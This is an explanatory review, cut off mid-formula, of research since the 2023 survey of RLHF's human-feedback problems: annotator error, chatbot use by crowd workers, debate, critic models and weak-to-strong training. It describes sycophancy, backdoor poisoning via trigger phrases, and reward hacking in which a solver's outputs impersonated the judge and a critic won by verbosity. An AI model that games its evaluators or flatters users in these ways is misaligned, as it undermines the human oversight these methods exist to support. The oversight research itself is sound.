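# What became of the human-feedback problems listed in the 2023 survey of RLHF

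## The 2023 survey and its ten problems with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgments of samples of its output. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. By mid-2023, RLHF was a key part of how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta prepared their chatbots for release.

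Thirty-two researchers, most of them at universities, published a survey of RLHF's weaknesses in July 2023. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted the problems by the stage of training at which they arise. Ten of them concern the human feedback itself: who gives it, what those people can judge, how a model can mislead them, and what form their answers take. For several of the ten, the survey stated plainly what nobody yet knew. More than three years later, those statements can be checked against the research that followed.

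### From judgments to a trained model

Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, and far more easily than they can write a formula that defines one. RLHF exploits that difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea's modern form to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning a goal from comparisons between behaviours. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Paul Christiano and five co-authors, 2017) set the pattern that language-model developers later adopted. A person compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour and said which was better, and the agent learned from a reward function fitted to those choices.

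For a language model, the process starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to continue text from the web, and then follows three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for each step from the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

The first step is to collect judgments. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They wrote example answers for an initial round of supervised training, then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The most common form of feedback in RLHF is the *preference comparison*, a judgment of which of two outputs is better, but not by how much.

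Step two is to fit a *reward model*, which gives any output a score r. In the usual version, the gap between two scores becomes a probability that a person would choose output A over output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

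In step three, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to write nonsense without one. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The annotators' judgments reached the policy only through the reward model, so a systematic error in those judgments could affect answers that no annotator saw.

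The method worked well enough to spread. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not to "human values" more broadly.

### Two models of what an annotator does

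Casper and colleagues write the collection of feedback as a single equation:

y = f(H, x, ε)

Here x is an example drawn from the policy (one output, or a batch of them), H is a human with a fixed set of desires, ε is random noise, and y is the feedback. The function f covers everything between seeing the example and recording a verdict. If this description were accurate, more data would fix many problems, because random noise averages out.

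In Appendix A the authors take their own equation apart. No single H exists, since feedback comes from many people, and a reward function may fail to capture the values of even one of them. People answer differently at different times and in different settings. Often a person also helps to produce the example, by steering a conversation with the model before rating it. And x may leave out facts about the world that decide whether the output is any good. Their replacement, in slightly simplified notation, is

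y = f(v(π, x), H, c)

The human H now comes from a population, c is the context in which that person gives feedback, and v is a *rendering function*, which turns the policy π and its output into what the person sees. A rendering can hide information, as a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene does, or add it, if evaluators have tools for inspecting the model's internals. In a companion equation, another person in another context can influence which examples come up for judgment.

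The fuller equation has no noise term. The variation that the simple equation treats as random now comes from differences between people, contexts and displays, which do not cancel out in a larger dataset. These differences may be large. In three RLHF projects that the survey cites, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. The fuller equation also makes several of the ten problems easier to place. For example, an annotator who lies on purpose is a bad draw of H, and an output whose flaw isn't shown to the annotator is a fault in v.

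### The ten problems

The table lists the ten problems in the survey's order, with the survey's label for each and a short version of the reason given in its Appendix B.

| Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them is difficult | Tractable | Developers can select and train evaluators better |
| Some evaluators have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Developers can select and train evaluators better |
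| Individual evaluators can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality assurance would help |
| People make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality assurance would help |
| Evaluators see only part of the picture (partial observability) | Tractable | Developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes |
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence has limits |
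| Models can mislead people and so game their evaluations | Fundamental | Human fallibility will persist, especially under pressure from a policy in training |
| Data collection can introduce harmful biases | Tractable | Developers can curate data better |
| Quality of feedback trades off against its cost | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Richness of feedback trades off against efficiency | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |

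The survey calls a problem *tractable* if better methodology could address it within RLHF, and *fundamental* if only a method outside RLHF could fully overcome it, although improvements to RLHF may still ease it. (In the printed text, fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but the surrounding argument makes sense only with a "not".) The survey describes the distinction as soft and some of its categories as marginal. For example, it labels simple mistakes tractable because developers can clearly do something about them, even though nobody can eliminate them.

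The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is even less clear for partial observability. The survey calls this problem tractable because evaluators can have all the information in the policy's observations. But it also says that presenting this information in a form people can follow may be hard, and that a shortage of time or attention has the same effect as missing information. Someone with ten minutes to read a long computer program will, in effect, see only part of it. The problem is then hard to distinguish from that of judging difficult tasks, which the survey calls fundamental.

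The word "fundamental" also covers two different kinds of problem, so the four labels are not equally pessimistic forecasts. Difficult tasks and misleading outputs arise from the limits of human judgment, and the natural response is *scalable oversight*, methods that let people supervise models on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. The other two problems are tradeoffs involving effort and budgets. With cheaper tools, developers could get more or richer feedback for the same money, which would be progress even though the tradeoffs would remain.

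### What the authors said nobody knew

The labels are judgments about what is possible in principle, so a few years of research can hardly refute them. The survey's statements about missing knowledge are a better measure of progress, because readers can check whether later work supplied that knowledge. Five of these statements are specific enough to check.

One problem concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The authors knew that pretrained models showed it before any RLHF and that RLHF could amplify it in some cases, but they wrote that the extent to which RLHF causes it "remains unclear".

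They were equally unsure whether *preference poisoning* was feasible. In this attack, an annotator gives deliberately false feedback to change what the trained model does. For instance, the annotator could plant a hidden backdoor by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. Casper and colleagues had reason for concern, since similar attacks had already succeeded with very few examples against instruction tuning, in which a model trains on instructions paired with answers.

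According to the survey, there had been no public research into the effects of how developers frame their instructions to annotators, or into the alternatives. This is perhaps the most surprising of the five gaps, because every RLHF project has to write such instructions and testing two versions against each other requires no new theory.

The remaining statements are about the form of feedback. A written comment carries much more information than a choice between two buttons. According to the survey, researchers had developed ways of inferring a reward from language but had not applied them to large language models. Several groups had already trained language models directly on written comments, without a reward model, but the survey's definition of RLHF excludes that work. The survey described fine-grained feedback, where people judge particular passages of an output or separate qualities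 such as correctness and relevance, as "not yet well studied nor widely adopted", though a few experiments existed.

The survey also lists broader open questions: which type of feedback is best for learning human goals, precisely how biases damage feedback, and how best to select and train evaluators. It also leaves open whether *AI feedback*, in which a model's judgments replace a person's, can safely augment human feedback. No single experiment could settle questions this broad, so they are poorer tests of progress.

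### Grading the follow-up

Four grades describe how much attention each question has received since July 2023. A question is *active* if several independent groups have worked on it, share data or benchmarks, and are still publishing, even if it remains unanswered for years. It is *thin* if the only follow-up is isolated papers. It is *bypassed* if developers have switched to another source of feedback without making progress on the question about people, and *unaddressed* if there is no substantial public work on it.

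Bypassing a problem with human feedback means avoiding it without solving it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, because collecting good human judgments is slow and can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. In mathematics, an automatic check can separate right answers from wrong ones without an annotator. These approaches make careless annotators less of a concern for developers, but they don't show how to make annotators more careful.

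All four grades depend on the public record, which is incomplete. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and outsiders do not know how much human and AI feedback went into the latest models. A company may well have tried many versions of its annotator instructions without publishing the results, so "unaddressed" means only that no public work has addressed the problem.

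Work that came after the survey also did not necessarily result from it. For example, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, one approach to judging difficult tasks, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems would argue before a human judge, on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) builds on their proposal and describes experiments with human debaters conducted in 2020 and 2022, before the survey. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models acting as judges made no comparable gains in most settings. Debate research would very likely be active today even if the survey had never appeared. Research on sycophancy also predates the survey, which cites a warning from 2021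 and measurements from 2022.

A citation is better evidence of influence, though still weak. Kaufmann and colleagues refer readers to the survey for a detailed discussion of how RLHF can go wrong. This shows that they knew the survey and found it useful, but it is little evidence that the survey changed anyone's research plans. An author shared with a later paper may be even weaker evidence. The survey's 32 authors worked at more than a dozen institutions, and many had already published on learning from human feedback, so some would probably have gone on to study these problems anyway.

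## Annotator mistakes, instructions and unstable preferences

Agreement rates of 63% to 77% between evaluators are not impressive, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Casper and colleagues cite these rates as evidence that evaluators hold different values, but the disagreement could have other causes. A tired annotator may click on the wrong answer. Two careful annotators may interpret "helpful" differently. Some people have no settled preference between the two answers and might choose differently another day.

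Agreement can be low even when annotators are careful. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. Two careful annotators picked at random will both choose A with probability 0.75² and both choose B with probability 0.25², so they will agree 62.5% of the time, about the bottom of the survey's range.

These problems also need different remedies. Supervision can reduce slips but can't fix an ambiguous instruction, and clarifying the instruction can't give people a preference they lack. Asking someone the same question twice helps distinguish the causes, because someone with an unusual reading of the instructions will probably repeat their answer, while a careless or undecided person often won't. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In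 this small sample, people disagreed with themselves about as often as the annotators in the survey's examples disagreed with one another.

### Catching careless work

Developers often pay annotators per example, which rewards haste. In image labelling, a manager can catch careless workers by checking their labels against the right answers, but a preference comparison usually has no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much harder this makes supervision. In its model, an annotator judges an item carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Even a careful judgment is a random draw from the range of opinion in the population.

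Suppose an expert rechecks some of an annotator's work, and that the population and the expert each favour the same answer with 75% probability. An annotator who is always careful will agree with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who tosses a coin on every fifth item will agree 60% of the time. Detecting such a small difference takes many checks. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items per annotator. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is enough checking that the company could reasonably have the experts do the labelling instead.

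Their alternative is to slip some items in twice and see whether the annotator gives the same answer. The probability of a match is

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the probability that even a careful annotator is, in effect, guessing the second time. If δ is 0.1, the careful annotator matches 95% of the time and the one who tosses a coin on every fifth item 86%. That gap is much easier to detect.

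The method depends on δ being small, which the paper describes as a reasonable assumption. The three-day retest casts some doubt on it. A match rate of 68% implies that η(1 − δ) is 0.36, but we cannot tell from the formula whether those ten people were often careless or were careful and often changed their minds. The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would pass the repeat test perfectly.

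Monitoring can also determine pay. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of contract with an ideal in which the company could observe annotators' effort directly. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of monitored items. With an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a test, it shrinks only like 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling the checks would cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus. The bonus does worse because annotators can respond to more accurate monitoring by easing off until they only just pass. These mathematical results give rates, not the amount of money a company would save.

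An older technique is to mix in "golden questions", whose answers the employer already knows. An overlapping group, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), concluded in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. For their golden questions, they chose the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most confident. They tested them against the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, with 90 annotators on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. People who answered every check correctly did better on the remaining items than those who didn't, and the gap was wider with golden questions. This is evidence that golden questions help detect poor work, but they are easy by design and reveal little about care on close calls. The experiment does not establish how much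 a bonus would improve anyone's work.

Without such checks, careless labels can go unnoticed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that if the same raters, working under sustained strain, supply both the training and test labels, a reward model can score well by reproducing their errors, though the size of this effect is unknown.

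Apathetic or hostile voters can also distort public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by visitors' votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if such voters cast 10% of the votes, a model's rank can change by up to five places.

There is still little research on monitoring and paying preference annotators. The two papers on incentives share several authors, and no company has published a trial of an incentive scheme on its own annotators.

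### Work handed to chatbots

The survey also warned that people were increasingly outsourcing their work to chatbots, which would defeat the purpose of human oversight. It cited a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model to summarise text.

The latest measurement suggests that AI use among survey participants depends heavily on where researchers recruit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use in a five-minute survey on drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They counted participants who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The signs aren't proof, and the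 Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised abuse, since 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses.

Countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but there had been only four before. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Nearly 30% of participants then gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% left no record of their keystrokes, which suggests that they had tampered with the survey page.

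Researchers in other fields report the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot-written responses. The true share is probably higher, because the most experienced researchers reported such responses more often and no reliable detector exists. Six of the 44 kept the responses in their data without treating them differently.

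All these figures concern written text, whereas a preference comparison takes one click. A finding from Xu and Malkin suggests that this difference matters. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots get right, compared with 91% of the others. They suspect that these people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest inattentively. An annotator who worked that way would give unreliable preference labels even without using a chatbot to choose them. Researchers are actively studying chatbot use by crowd workers, but there is still no public figure for how many preference labels come from chatbots.

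### What the instructions ask for

Annotation guidelines rely on words such as "helpful" and "harmless". One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can apply their reading consistently, so giving them the same item twice will not reveal the difference. Guidelines also leave annotators to decide what to do when two principles conflict, for example when a tired user wants advice and the cautious reply is to see a doctor. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this leeway "alignment discretion" and measures how annotators in two public datasets implicitly ranked competing principles.

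The survey said research was missing on how changing the instructions affects people's feedback. The clearest experiment so far used a simple driving game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people two short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. People could compare the routes by adding up the points in each (*partial return*) or by asking how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available (*regret*). For example, a lottery ticket has a higher partial return if it wins, but buying it is a mistake as measured by regret whether or not it wins.

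An RLHF algorithm has to assume some such rule. If people use a different one, it can misread what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to bring people's choices closer to the rule that the algorithm assumed, in three ways:

- **Showing reward information.** Participants saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen. Their choices moved significantly towards the displayed measure, with about 40 people in each group. This was a proof of concept, since developers wouldn't need RLHF if they already knew the true rewards.
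- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two measures and practised using it. With ten people per group, both kinds of training worked in the same game. When participants moved to a new game, only the partial-return training had a significant effect on their choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out.
- **Rewording the question.** One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each had nine people. The question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return, while the one about decision-making had no significant effect.

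The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route was likely to lead. The only significant shift was towards regret.

These results show that a question's wording can change the data, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is for chatbots. The groups were very small, and participants had learned in advance how the task was scored, so there was a true reward to compare their choices with. Most RLHF for chatbots judges single answers rather than sequences of decisions, and the rules largely coincide for single decisions. The paper acknowledges early contributions from Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the survey.

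Two studies come closer to chatbot data. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a task labelling hate speech and offensive language. The labels differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested different ways of collecting chatbot preferences. Its reward model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines and notes on the task written by a language model, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and chatbots. Because the guidelines and notes were added together, the separate effect of the guidelines, or of their wording, is unknown.

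No public study appears to have given annotators differently worded guidelines for the same chatbot answers and then compared the models trained on their feedback. The survey's question has received little attention, mostly in related settings.

### Answers without a settled preference

Better supervision and clearer guidelines both assume that the annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, challenge that assumption. None of the paper's four authors worked on the survey. Their argument has five steps:

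1. RLHF treats each label as a measurement of a preference that the annotator already holds.
2. Survey research shows that people often answer without one. In a classic study from 1964, people asked the same political questions at different times gave answers that were only weakly related. Other experiments show people forming preferences on the spot, under the influence of wording or context.
3. Judgments about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, resemble those survey questions. The authors accept that people often do have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better.
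4. A genuine preference should survive a change of day or an unimportant change of wording, so inconsistent answers are evidence that it is weak or missing.
5. Annotators in existing datasets are often inconsistent, and the inconsistency leans in one direction.

They conclude that developers should check whether labels measure preferences before deciding how to combine them.

The evidence for the last step comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people gave scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the authors found 44 cases where someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt from the same model, and sorted them into four types.

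| Type of response | What lies behind it | One person's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
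| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still forming | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 1 | Use for training |

The table does not show how common each type is, because the authors selected only inconsistent cases. They assigned the types partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so the large number of non-attitudes partly reflects their judgment. The cases also did not have to share the same preceding conversation, and a different conversation could change how good a reply seems.

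PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, tested the effect of wording with seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which it considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the judgments on those three pairs, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Across all seven pairs, about 36% of judgments differed by at least 15 points, but that figure is less informative because the prompts in the other four pairs differed in meaning and should have received different scores.

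When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift that filtering produces, but if the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

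Neither figure shows that the consistent annotators were right. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could by itself explain some of the link between consistency and severity. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

A more basic reply is that inconsistent choices can still reflect a preference. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn it. The usual reward model would score A about 1.1 points higher than B. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a choice can be defensible, but they object that answers can look similar when people have no preference or are responding to irrelevant features such as wording or order.

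The first of these worries is less serious than it looks. If annotators made enough random choices between answers A and B, each would win about half the time, and the reward model should correctly learn that neither is better. In practice, noise is not quite harmless. When Wu reversed half the labels, which left no usable signal, the reward model's scores tended to rise with answer length.

Irrelevant features are a bigger problem. If annotators pick answer A 75% of the time because it appears on the left, developers can remove that advantage by shuffling the positions. But shuffling won't help if annotators pick A because it sounds confident. The tone is part of the answer, so the reward model will learn to reward it. Developers can't tell from a single label whether an annotator was swayed by A's tone or weakly preferred its content.

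The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits the weak-preference view quite well. People made the same choice 68% of the time, which is the rate expected if a person picks a favoured answer 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2²). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". Differences in preference strength would produce this pattern, although a gap this size could be chance in so small a sample. Scores and comparisons are also different tests, since a person may use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next and still rank two answers the same way.

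In Wu's experiment, fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This is good evidence against relying on annotators' explanations, but weaker evidence against relying on their choices, since people may have trusted the page and some of their explanations still matched the original choice.

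Inattention could also explain some of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content. Golden questions and repeated items would work better together than separately. An annotator who gets the golden questions right but contradicts earlier answers on close calls is probably careful and undecided, and withholding a bonus would punish honesty. One who passes both tests and still disagrees with other annotators may be reading the guidelines differently or may have different values.

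The survey discussed preferences that change with context mainly as a difficulty for reward models. Still only a few papers, most of them from 2026, examine them as a problem with the labels themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small share of items might be enough to reveal a problem, but nobody yet knows how small that share can be.

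## Tasks that people cannot judge well

Annotators who understand the guidelines, have good intentions and take enough time can still approve wrong answers. Casper and colleagues distinguish this problem from carelessness and missing information, and argue that RLHF can never fully overcome it. They expect it to be worst with models that outperform people, because it is very hard to predict how people will misjudge work beyond their own ability.

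Casper and colleagues first cite an OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), for the finding that people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time. The study asked paid workers to find faults in short summaries of longer texts. Its clearest measurement comes from a harder test, in which workers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Other workers, who had the full text, found the intended flaw only 27% of the time.

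This poor result doesn't show that the flaws were beyond human understanding. The person who planted a flaw could recognise it. The workers were also told to read only as much as they needed, so they may have missed some flaws by stopping too early. People may overlook a flaw but recognise it once someone points it out, or they may be unable to confirm it even then. Most research since 2023 deals with the first case.

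### Critics that point out flaws

If checking a criticism is easier than finding one, an AI model can help by suggesting criticisms. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed some workers up to eight model-written critiques beside each summary, and these workers found the planted flaw 45% of the time. Of the criticisms they made, 71% were valid, compared with 73% for people working alone, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the assistant or the people did alone.

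OpenAI then tried critics on data from its own RLHF pipeline. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, cite the survey for the claim that weak human evaluation is a fundamental limitation of RLHF. They trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. Training it required people to judge critiques, which is difficult if nobody knows whether the code has a bug, so contractors put the bugs in themselves:

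1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor, who knows where the bug is, compares several critiques of the altered code.
4. The critic trains on these ratings through RLHF.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. The first two causes are closer to what the survey calls tractable,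 since better pay or better matching of reviewers to tasks might reduce them.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nonexistent bugs.

The critic found problems in ChatGPT's existing training data too. The researchers ran it on answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code, and asked a person to review each answer in which it reported a problem. The reviewer substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. Without critiques, a second annotator gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the reviewers saw only answers that it had flagged.

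McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on critic-assisted feedback produces a better model. They write that the ideal test would compare a model trained on assisted feedback with one trained on unassisted feedback, but they judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would help. That assumption could be wrong, because a critic with a consistent bias could pass that bias on to every annotator who uses it.

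The benefit also depends on what the assistant shows people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could see the evidence the AI had found, which implies they judged about 85% of the 280 correctly.

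When raters also saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to do harm. Even perfect human judgment on the 280 sentences would bring overall accuracy to only about 93.5%, because the remaining errors are in the AI's confident verdicts, which no person checks.

### Debate

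A critic can mislead people as well as help them, so debate adds an opponent whose task is to expose misleading arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, quoting from the story, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. Software marked which quotations were genuine.

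With debate, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. People scored 78% with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. AI judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. They became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Supporters of debate had hoped for this, since it suggests that stronger debaters would make the truth easier to recognise.

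But these judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with AI judges. Co-author David Lindner also co-wrote the survey. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then it did no better than letting the judge read the article. When judge and debaters had the same information, as in the mathematics and logic tasks, debate had little or no advantage. Much of debate's early success therefore probably came from giving judges information they lacked.

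Later work has looked for conditions in which debate helps a judge who can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which cites the survey, paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

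In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Extra rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique might replace a full debate with less computation. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

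The human trial in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also involved no hidden text. Its 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

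These gains are encouraging, but each question had only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The percentages for single judges are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If the group was that small, the trial shows that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that people who read a debate reliably do better than chance.

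All of these experiments used debate to judge answers from models that had finished training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it during training. One model alternated between solving mathematics problems and criticising solutions. A weaker model read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

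Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell, a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked a little higher and stayed near its peak. The best scores were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate thus recovered 45% of the possible improvement:

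(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The more useful result is that accuracy stayed high, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. But debate brought its own form of reward hacking. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers think debate training will produce models that fool the judge unless developers restrict the players.

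### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critics and debate are attempts to improve the judgments. Weak-to-strong training accepts flawed judgments and tries to get a good model out of them anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI:

1. A small model learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
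2. A large model trains on the small model's labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, to show how well it could have done.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

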